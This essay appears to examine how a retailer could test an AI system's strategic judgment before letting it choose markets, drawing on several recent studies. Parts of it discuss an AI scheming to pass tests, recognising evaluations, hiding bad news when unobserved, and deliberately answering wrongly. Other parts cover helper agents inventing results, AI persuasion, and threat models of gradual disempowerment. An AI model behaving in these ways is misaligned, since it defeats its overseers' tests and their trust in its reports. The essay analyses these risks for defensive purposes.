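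A subtler weakness of trials on the real task is that they reveal less about an AI system's other abilities than about a person's. When a job applicant writes a good plan for a Polish store, the employer can infer a lot about what else that person can do, because human abilities come in familiar combinations. People have much less experience of how abilities go together in AI systems. A system might write an excellent plan but fail to notice that two of the suppliers in it are the same company. The programme also assumes that developers have found another way to rule out scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well to pass.

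### From work that people can check to work they can't

A work test is meant to predict how well the AI will do on tasks that nobody can check. Greenblatt and Stastny would ideally like a curve showing how well a system does on tasks of a given difficulty and length, depending on how closely people supervised it in training.

Suppose a developer trains three versions of a system to write market-entry plans. Graders spend five minutes on each plan from the first version, an hour on each from the second and a day on each from the third. A panel of experts then spends a month checking new plans from all three. If the panel finds 78%, 80% and 81% of the plans sound, closer supervision made little difference, which is some reason to expect good work even on plans too complicated for the panel to check. If it finds 40%, 60% and 80% sound, the system's quality depends heavily on how thoroughly graders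 checked its work. The third version's 80% is much less reassuring in that case, because its plans may get worse once they are too complicated for a grader to check in a day.

The same set-up can show whether a developer has tuned a system to its tests. The developer uses quick checks to pick the best of several training methods, then has the expert panel re-examine the winner. If the winner's score drops by more than random grading errors would explain, the quick checks were rewarding plans that only looked good.

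Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect the measurements to be this clear, and think developers will end up making a best guess. They expect behavioural tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance. They think the testing would probably be a mess if developers had only a few months, because it depends on human judgment, which is hard to speed up.

Long tasks are easier to test than they seem. A developer could run a trial one-fifth as long as the planned delegation, and in that time an AI working 50 times as fast as a person could complete a project that would take many people several years. Checking the project is harder, because people might need many months or years to understand it. The retailer would also have to wait for Polish customers to decide, even if the AI planned the expansion in an afternoon.

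### Withholding everything after 2020

Developers can do some of the checking against history. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, suggests that they could train a system without any data from after 2020, then check whether it forecasts better than people and whether it discovers the main results that researchers have found since.

A retailer could ask such a system to plan an expansion into Poland starting in 2021 and see whether, without prompting, it raised risks such as a war in Ukraine, a jump in energy prices or a shortage of shipping containers. The fair comparison is with what human planners wrote in 2020, since a good strategist might reasonably have missed some of these events.

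As with leak-free backtests, the existing models trained only on old text are too small to stand in for the system a company would use. A developer would have to train a full-sized model only on data up to 2020. Even then, a success would mostly be evidence for the developer's training method, because the tested model would be a different version from the one the developer sells.

### When the original researchers graded the work

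Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a version of the unpublished-research test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

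Reviewers rejected both of the AI agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions did not follow from their evidence. One agent tried a handful of signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". A reviewer of the other paper objected that the agent appeared to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested. An AI writing a market-entry plan could make the same kind of mistake by checking rents in three Polish cities and concluding that the whole country was too expensive.

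The agents' activity logs help explain the failures. The agent studying personas had planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

These results could be too harsh. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the unspent budgets and abandoned plans don't depend on anyone's preferences, and a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The bigger limitation is that there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models.

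The experiment also shows why an organisation should run the test instead of asking experts to predict the result. Before the results came in, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents got past all but one of their technical obstacles by themselves.

The retailer could copy this design with little extra work. After its managers have spent three months studying a country, it can give the AI the same question before they circulate their findings, then have them grade the answer. They will know which local facts matter and which tempting shortcuts fail. To reduce bias, the retailer could also have them grade an outside consultant's plan, without telling them who wrote which.

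### Grading the reasoning

Reviewers who don't know the right answer can still judge whether someone reached a conclusion sensibly. Clymer proposes grading AI agents on how they update their beliefs in response to new evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding answers just for matching their own views, he would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.

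For a market-entry plan, the graders could ask:

- Did the AI consider serious alternatives, including staying out?
- Did it look at how often similar entries have failed?
- Did it say what evidence would change its recommendation?
- Does the recommendation fit its own forecasts?
- Could the retailer survive if the main assumption were wrong?

There is some evidence that people can apply criteria like these consistently. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other fields where nobody can look up the answer. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities including centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the argument), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity and irrelevant material.

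In one test, up to six people independently rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only for a reason, not because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the separate scores, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by about 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Social pressure may explain some of that convergence, despite the instruction. But the raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. Managers who disagree about entering Vietnam might likewise agree on which objections are serious.

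Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These figures imply that each accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the actual 75% is only modestly better than chance. A vendor could exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written plans to many reviewers and publicising the few that passed.

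Graders should not know who wrote a plan or how it turned out, since knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. Hiding the author is difficult. Cooper and colleagues concealed the source of each critique, but the raters could often tell when a language model had written it. The retailer could have an editor put every plan into the same format and remove stock phrases.

### Do good ratings predict good results?

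Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. For instance, they might all favor plans with detailed risk tables even if such tables don't increase profits. Cooper and colleagues defend the assumption that good arguments lead to good conclusions mainly by observing that people normally use arguments to reach conclusions. That doesn't show how much conclusions improve when arguments do.

The retailer could check this on its own history by asking outsiders to rate the board papers for its 20 past entries, without telling them the results, and then comparing the ratings with profits. With 20 cases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to pass the 5% test used earlier. If the true correlation were 0.3, the retailer would need about 68 entries, or 17 years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

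Smaller decisions show sooner whether ratings of reasoning predict results. If ratings of the reasoning behind 300 store sites don't predict which stores do well, the retailer has little reason to trust such ratings when choosing a country. If they do, that is encouraging, but choosing a country also involves politics, competitors and supply chains, which hardly vary between two towns in Poland.

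### When reviewers reward persuasion

A reviewer may also give a plan high marks because it is convincing, and AI systems have become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last of four experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

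An expert with a week to check a business plan is probably harder to fool than a member of the public in one of those online chats. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained that the agents' papers were dense and hard to follow. But training a system on reviewers' ratings gives it practice at pleasing reviewers. Clymer concedes that a system trained this way could learn to make its reasoning *appear* reasonable.

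Critics of Clymer's proposal worry most about mistakes that are hard to notice. For one commenter, spotting and fixing a language model's mistakes in mathematics or unusual code seems to take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer would train systems to look for subtle mistakes in their own work. That is reasonable for mistakes that people can eventually recognise, but graders can't teach a system to find mistakes they never notice themselves.

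In the persuasion study, the AI's advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly, and coached human experts could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A more practical remedy may therefore be for the retailer to limit a plan to ten pages, give reviewers several days, and not let them discuss it with the AI that wrote it.

The evaluator should also test the reviewers. Suppose it prepares 40 plans with one serious flaw each, such as a rent figure in the wrong currency, and has someone polish the writing in half of them. If reviewers catch 16 of the 20 flaws in the plain plans but only nine of the 20 in the polished ones, the polish is making flaws harder to notice. Reviewers could also read a rebuttal by a second AI. This resembles established research in which AI systems debate each other to help people judge, though a debater can also make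 an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw.

### Were the written reasons the real ones?

Suppose the AI recommends Poland, and its plan gives low wages as the reason. Perhaps the enthusiastic tone of the board paper led the AI to choose Poland, and it found the argument about wages afterwards. Reviewers would then be grading reasoning that had no effect on the choice.

The retailer can test this by changing the facts in the briefing. If wages are decisive, doubling them should weaken the recommendation. If the AI still recommends Poland and now cites low rents, its stated reasons don't reliably explain its choices. Such tests reveal only the influences that someone thinks to vary, and testers can easily overlook one such as the tone of a board paper.

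Activity logs provide another check because they record what an agent searched for and calculated. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final papers, so a reviewer who read only those papers would not have known about them. The retailer should ask to see the log as well as the plan. If the plan claims to compare six countries but the AI looked up rents in only two, reviewers can see the problem without knowing anything about Vietnam.

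### Letting AI do the grading

Expert review is slow. Even short critiques took Cooper and colleagues' raters about 5 to 15 minutes each, and grading a full research paper can take days. Using another AI as the grader could save time, but AI graders sometimes miss things that experts notice.

One argument in Cooper and colleagues' collection is meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the assumption that her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9.

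GPT-5, the best model in that study, did better but still did worse than the human raters. On 209 critiques that two experts had rated, the second expert's scores differed from the first's by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5's. Asking models to reason at length before rating made little difference. The study dates from September 2025, so newer models may have closed some of the gap.

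AI reviewers also took part in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. It was also too lenient, usually returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

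The retailer should therefore test an AI grader on a mix of good and bad plans that people have already judged. It should also avoid a grader built on the same model as the strategist. Suppose 20% of the AI's plans contain a serious error and an independent grader catches 80% of those errors. Then 4% of plans have an undetected error. Now suppose the grader shares the false assumptions behind half of the errors, so it misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest. Then 12% of plans have an undetected error (10% + 0.2 × 10%).

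### Simulated companies and crises

Unlike shadow operation, a simulation can test how an AI copes with the results of its own decisions. The retailer can simulate ten years of the chain's operations in an afternoon and add a currency crisis in year three.

Success in the simulation would carry over to the real company only under certain conditions. Simulated customers and competitors would have to respond to prices and new stores much as real ones do. The simulation would have to include the important risks, even those its designers didn't think of. The AI would have to succeed by methods that also work outside the simulation, rather than by exploiting a quirk in the software, such as a rival that never cuts prices on Sundays. It would also have to behave the same way when the money is real. Nobody can fully confirm these conditions for market entry, because that would require knowing exactly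 how Polish customers would respond to a new chain, which is much of what the retailer needs a strategist to judge.

Simulations are better used as qualifying tests, which a system must pass before anyone considers it further. Suppose 95% of good strategists would pass one, but so would 60% of bad ones. An executive who thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is good should raise that to only about 28% if it passes, but lower it to about 3% if it fails.

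Games can reveal a basic weakness in how a system learns. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they had learned, but didn't improve. A system that can't learn from quick and clear feedback in a game is unlikely to learn from the slow and confusing results of opening stores. Even if a system does learn the game, it may still judge poorly whether to open stores in Poland.

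### When the system recognises a test

All these tests rely on the AI behaving the same way after it takes charge. It may behave differently if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues that they are tests. A made-up proposal, for example, may have too many round numbers, no unresolved details and exactly the information needed to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible.

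Even an AI that isn't deceitful might give the cautious textbook answer on an obvious test, then take more risks with a messy real proposal. An AI that is deliberately hiding something would be worse, because it could behave well in exactly the cases its testers see.

Suppose an AI would hide bad news in 20% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, each test has a 2% chance of exposing the problem, and the AI has a 36% chance of passing 50 in a row. If it recognises 98% of tests, that chance rises to 82%. After 50 clean results, a retailer using the earlier formula for disasters would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the AI hides bad news in at most 6% of cases. That conclusion would be wrong because the formula only works if tests and real cases are alike.

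The retailer can partly measure this problem by mixing 20 real proposals with 20 invented ones and asking a separate copy of the AI which are which. If the copy gets 36 right, it can easily recognise the tests. Getting about half right would suggest it is guessing, but this is less conclusive because an AI could hide its ability by giving wrong answers on purpose.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest misleading the AI about some aspect of a test, if necessary by building a fake world for it, to see whether its behaviour changes. This may be very difficult. In the discussion of Clymer's post, one critic argues that developers would have to severely restrict an AI's knowledge to stop it from telling original research apart from problems that people already know how to grade, and that this might make it much worse at research. Another points out that any system trained to look well-behaved will look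 that way, so its appearance is weak evidence of what it will do later.

For routine decisions, such as where to open stores, a retailer has a simpler option. It can give the AI the same forms and real proposals before and after it delegates the decisions, so that the AI may have no easy way to tell whether its answer will take effect. This works less well over time, because the AI will notice when the stores it recommended start to appear in the accounts.

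Even a system that never recognises a test may behave differently after delegation because its situation changes. It will spend real money, deal with landlords who are trying to mislead it, and read its own earlier plans, where it may gradually come to treat a guess about Polish wages as fact. A short test can't reproduce years of such accumulated decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want people to keep checking on delegation after it begins, and the retailer can do this by having its managers review unannounced random samples of the AI's decisions.

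## What people trust when quality is hard to see

The retailer's executives will form an opinion of the AI long before anyone finishes testing it. They will read its memos, hear that it topped a leaderboard, and see how its first stores do. Each of these is a proxy, a visible measure that people use in place of the quality they care about. Some reliance on proxies is unavoidable because nobody can observe strategic judgment directly.

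A proxy usually replaces the quality it stands for gradually. An executive at a retailer wonders whether an AI has good judgment. That could take decades to establish, so the executive answers an easier question instead, such as whether the AI's memo on Poland was impressive. The retailer then adds an easy measure to its procedures, perhaps a minimum benchmark score for any system it buys. Vendors start working towards that score. A few years later, the executives who chose the measure have left, and their successors think good judgment means a high score.

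### What the visible signs track

| What executives see | What it tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Skill at questions with known answers | Skill at deciding which questions matter for Vietnam |
| Fluency | Command of language and of how good plans usually read | Whether the rents in the plan are right |
| Stated confidence | Accuracy, if someone has checked the system's calibration | Nearly everything, if nobody has |
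| Speed | Computing power and the length of the analysis | Whether a longer analysis would have changed the answer |
| Agreement with the leaders | Freedom from obvious blunders, and knowledge of what the leaders like | Every case in which the leaders are wrong |
| A few good quarters | Recent results, including the effects of luck and the economy | Slow damage and rare disasters |

Fluency misleads people partly because it used to be a better sign of careful thought. A junior manager who writes a clear plan has probably spent days thinking about it. A language model can write an equally polished plan whether or not it has compared rents in different countries, so executives who learned to judge plans written by people may give the model's plan too much credit.

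Good quarterly results can even be a sign of bad decisions. An AI could improve new stores' early figures by cutting staff training and advertising, and the damage would appear only later. Until then, outcome bias would lead the executives to credit the AI with good decisions.

A system that does well on one kind of task may also fail on another. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at BCG. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it produced work of 40% higher quality than those who didn't. On problems beyond its abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution. Today's models can do far more than GPT-4, but an executive who has only seen a system do well still can't tell where its abilities end.

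### How much a good score is worth

Suppose the retailer compares many systems on a benchmark whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true judgment, where 0 would mean the scores were useless and 1 would mean they tracked judgment perfectly.

Suppose each score is the sum of the system's judgment and everything else that affects the result, such as practice on similar questions. If judgment has a variance of 1, and the other influences are unrelated to judgment and have a variance of 3, the scores have a variance of 4. The standard deviation is then 1 for judgment and 2 for the scores, so the correlation between them is 1/2.

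A system that scores two standard deviations above average on the benchmark is therefore four units above average. Judgment supplies a quarter of the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for one of those four units. One unit is one standard deviation of judgment, so the system's judgment is probably only about one standard deviation above average. In general, if everything follows a bell curve, expected judgment equals the score times the correlation between judgment and score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average.

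Individual systems vary widely around that average. Among systems with the same score, judgment has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, so this outstanding scorer has about a 12% chance of having below-average judgment.

Testing more systems helps, but judgment improves less than the top score does. The top scorer among 20 systems will typically score about 1.9 standard deviations above average and be 0.9 above average in judgment. With 1,000 systems, those figures rise to about 3.2 and 1.6. The retailer should still prefer the higher scorer but expect only half of its advantage to be real.

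A second proxy helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose a system scores two standard deviations above average on two measures, each with a correlation of 0.5 with judgment. One measure alone would put its expected judgment 1 standard deviation above average. Using both raises that to 1.6 if the other influences on the two measures are unrelated. If both mostly reward good writing, as measures of fluency and ratings from hurried reviewers might, the second adds almost nothing.

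### When someone works on the score itself

This calculation assumes that vendors built their systems without trying to raise the score. Once they try, the correlation of 0.5 may no longer hold. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable when people make it a target.

Here are four imaginary systems before and after their vendors train them on questions like the benchmark's.

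| System | True judgment | Score before | Gain from training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 71 | 11 | 82 |
| C | 60 | 59 | 26 | 85 |
| D | 50 | 52 | 36 | 88 |

The original scores ranked the systems correctly. But the vendors with the weakest systems had the most to gain from training for the test, so they trained for it the most, which reversed the ranking. A retailer that buys the top scorer now gets the worst system. Statistical shrinkage can't cause this reversal, because it makes a high score weaker evidence of quality without making it a sign of poor quality.

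This can happen without anyone cheating, since training on reviewers' ratings can have the same effect. The retailer can also cause the problem itself if its executives keep rewriting the AI's instructions until they like its memos, because this optimises the AI to agree with them.

The retailer can look for this with a new test that no vendor has seen. Suppose the new test, like the old benchmark, has a correlation of 0.5 with judgment, but its errors have different causes. Systems that scored two standard deviations above average on the old benchmark should then average 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on the new test (0.5 × 0.5 × 2). If training for the old benchmark has destroyed its link with judgment, their average should be about the mean. One system's result isn't enough to tell which is true, because scores on the new test vary by about one standard deviation. By the standard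 used earlier for telling skill from luck, the retailer would need to test about 24 systems that scored this high on the old benchmark.

### Following advice that is wrong

Experiments on how people use AI advice suggest that executives will not reliably notice when a proxy has misled them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants at the Wharton School and online. Each participant had seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

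Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident than people without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

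Sneider tells executives that decision-makers follow AI 80% of the time when it is wrong, which overstates the result. The 80% comes from the first experiment (359 participants) and counts only the cases in which people chose to open the chat. Across all the experiments, the figure was 73%. In the first experiment, people opened the chat in 53% of the cases where the AI was faulty, so they consulted it and took its wrong answer in about 42% of all the faulty cases (0.53 × 0.80). Many would have given the same wrong answer unaided, since people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

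It was reasonable for participants to trust the chatbot at first, because they had no reason to expect that someone had sabotaged half of its answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they asked the chatbot for, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they still accepted most of them.

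*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's track record. Students first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser built on GPT-4.5. Over the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded the student in that last discussion.

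| Adviser's first four answers | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who received feedback trusted the bad adviser less, but their 61% switching rate was still well above the roughly 40% expected by chance. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how often students switched, although they rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the consistently right one. They apparently had some suspicion but did not act on it.

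The two columns come from experiments run at different times, so a third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This time the adviser's last argument was always false, and it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When students got feedback, the adviser with the good record talked 67% of them out of the correct answer, compared with 21% for the adviser with the bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

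The same experiment measured how much the adviser's explanations mattered by showing some students only its answer. The wrong answer alone changed 17% of minds, compared with 42% when students discussed it with the adviser. Some of that gap may come from the back-and-forth rather than the explanations. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgments when an AI expressed high confidence. The effect lasted after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. An executive who consults a confident AI may therefore feel surer about Poland and mistake that feeling for independent support.

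These studies tested mostly students or online workers on puzzles, so their percentages won't carry over to a board. But a board choosing markets is much more like the group that got no feedback, and Jones and colleagues raise this concern about business decisions in general. Unless the retailer deliberately scores the AI's forecasts, its executives' trust may depend very little on how good the AI is.

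### Rejecting advice that is right

Earlier research seemed to find the opposite problem. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

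People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Among those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In another task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half as large as people's, but those who had seen its forecasts were again less likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing their own usually had no significant effect on their confidence in themselves.

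Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw that the model's were more accurate. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even the people who saw this chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen its forecasts. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

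The two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants mostly chose the model when they had not seen it make mistakes. Logg's participants also faced a different choice, between an algorithm and other advisers, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Professionals who forecast regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. The retailer's managers are more like those professionals than like students, so they may start out too sceptical.

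Much of the remaining difference seems to come from whether people can see the mistakes. Nobody can predict a student's exact percentile, so Dietvorst's model was repeatedly wrong where people could see it. The faulty chatbots made worse mistakes, but people without feedback had no easy way to notice them.

This creates a bad incentive for vendors. An AI whose probabilities for 200 events are scored will be visibly wrong many times, so executives may trust it less than an AI that writes confident memos about the distant future and may never be visibly wrong. Publishing the AI's errors beside the managers' own is fairer, but Dietvorst's participants saw that comparison and still turned away from the better forecaster.

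*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) argues that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The retailer could let managers adjust the AI's sales estimates by up to 5%. They might then use a good system they would otherwise have rejected, but they might also become comfortable with a bad one, so their greater willingness to use the AI would not be evidence about its judgment.

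### What executives say about trusting AI

In August and September 2025, Capgemini's research institute surveyed 500 senior executives at companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Capgemini is a consulting company that sells AI services, so it benefits if executives think their competitors are adopting AI. According to a summary by Sneider, who is also a consultant, one in six executives said they actively used AI in strategic decisions, and more than half said they used it at least selectively. Only 41% of chief executives and finance chiefs reported above-average trust in its output. Just 1% of the executives thought AI could make strategic decisions on its own within three years.

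More than half also reported significant improvements in speed, foresight and creativity. An executive can easily notice that a report took 20 minutes instead of five hours, but a claim of better foresight is only an impression unless forecasts are scored.

These figures show how much executives say they trust AI, but not why. Two-thirds said that clearer rules on governance and accountability would help them use it more effectively, which suggests that they worry about responsibility as well as accuracy. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, an opinion essay from a business-education company, suggests a less admirable motive, the wish to avoid blame. A bad decision can damage a leader's career, but if an algorithm made it, the company can treat it as a problem with the vendor. The essay offers no data on how common this motive is. If it is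 common, some executives will delegate to systems that they don't think are especially good.

Sneider gives no figure for how many companies compare AI advice with later results, and none of the boardroom cases described earlier came with published scores. Companies may still be making these comparisons. Only 11% of the executives in the survey said they publicly disclosed using AI in business decisions, so a company that checks AI advice against results may well not disclose it.

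The retailer can test whether its executives place more trust in the more accurate memos. It could take 40 old AI memos whose forecasts have since resolved, hide the results, and ask executives to rate their trust in each memo from 1 to 10, then compare the ratings with the memos' Brier scores. With 40 memos, the correlation between trust and accuracy would need to be at least about 0.26 to pass the 5% test used earlier. If it is well below that, the retailer has little reason to treat an executive's trust in a memo as evidence of the memo's accuracy.

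### When measurable success steers an institution

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes where reliance on proxies could lead. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A company can test a thousand ways to persuade a customer to buy a coat, because it sees the sales. It can't use the same method to help her work out whether the coat will make her life better. Christiano argues that machine learning, which amounts to trial and error on a huge scale, will widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on other goals.

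Institutions will therefore increasingly base decisions on what they can measure, such as profits instead of value to customers, or reported crimes instead of safety. At first this works, because improving the measures usually advances the goals too. As AI systems get better at improving the measures, this stops being true. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and to fix them with better measures and new rules. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to work out how to fix it. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

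In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues add a reason why institutions might stop correcting themselves, one that doesn't require an AI that plots to take over. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions depend less on people, who lose much of their power to object. Replacing people can still make sense for each organisation, because one that keeps slower and more expensive humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. People's loss of influence in one area also spreads to others, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law.

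At the retailer, the early stages would look like success, with the AI picking the markets, costs falling and profits rising. But fewer managers would attend the meetings, so fewer people would be there to object, as a director did at the family company, that a plan would mislead customers or harm a town.

Both arguments are forecasts about society, and neither rests on a measured trend in how well institutions serve people. I find the mechanism in Christiano's argument more convincing than any particular prediction about where it leads, because the experiments above show a small version of it, in which people's trust depended on what they could see.

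### Whether competition corrects bad delegation

A serious objection to both arguments is that companies that hand decisions to bad systems should lose money, and their competitors should learn from it. This is fairly true of algorithmic trading, where a bad system's losses show up quickly. Courts and customers can correct mistakes too. Sneider describes how the chief executive of Krafton, a video game company, consulted ChatGPT about avoiding a $250 million payment. A Delaware judge found the resulting actions improper and ordered the company to reinstate an executive it had removed. That correction came quickly because someone had clearly lost out and could sue.

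Correction is much slower when results take years. If the retailer needs three years to judge an entry and makes four a year, it will have made about 12 before it can judge the first. Delay also affects whole industries. Suppose 5% of retailers delegate market entry this year and the share doubles every year, reaching 80% after four years. If bad entries take five years to show, most of the industry will have delegated before anyone sees the first failures.

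Competition also needs competitors who do things differently. If most retailers use systems built on similar models, they may all underestimate the same political risk in the same countries. None will look worse than its rivals until the risk materialises, and then all will suffer at once. Some harms also never reach the company's accounts. A system that raises profits by confusing customers about prices will outperform one that makes prices clear as long as customers don't notice, so competition would spread the confusing pricing.

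A company that discovers its mistake still needs people who can take over the decisions. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopies which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at making diagnoses without it. After ten years of delegation, the retailer may have nobody left who has ever chosen a country. It could prevent this by having managers keep making some decisions themselves. But that would cost money every year and bring no measurable benefit until the AI failed, so a company focused on quarterly results would be tempted to cut it.

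## From a record to a grant of authority

None of these tests can prove that an AI system has good strategic judgment. But the retailer still has to decide who chooses its markets, and leaving that job with the managers is also risky, since half of their entries have failed. The AI only has to be likely to choose better than the managers, which is a much lower standard than being right every time.

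How sure the retailer needs to be that the AI is better than its managers depends on what it could lose. Suppose delegating a decision gains *G* on average if the AI is better and loses *L* if it is worse. Delegation pays when the probability that the AI is better exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). For a small Polish shop with a one-year lease, *G* might be €100,000 and *L* €50,000, so the retailer needs to be only 33% sure. For a large entry into Vietnam, *G* might be €1 million and *L* €19 million, because the retailer can't easily get its money back. It would need to be 95% sure. A break clause in a lease reduces *L*, so the retailer needs less proof.

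Waiting for more evidence has a cost too. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being better than the managers at choosing store sites, and that delegating the choice would gain €1 million a year if it is better and lose €1 million a year if it is worse. Delegating now would gain €200,000 a year on average. A conclusive one-year test would forgo that €200,000 but raise the expected gain to €600,000 a year afterwards, because the retailer would delegate only if the AI proved better. The higher gain would make up the forgone €200,000 within six months of the test ending. A conclusive test of choosing countries would take decades, so waiting for one would in effect leave that choice to the managers permanently.

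### A staged scheme

The retailer can therefore extend the AI's authority in stages, starting with decisions where mistakes do little harm and results come quickly. The numbers below are illustrative, and the retailer should set its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | Criterion | Stopping rule | Rule for a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backtest on 300 archived questions | Significantly better Brier score than the managers' forecasts at the time | One scored run per version, and five versions per set of questions | Take the backtest |
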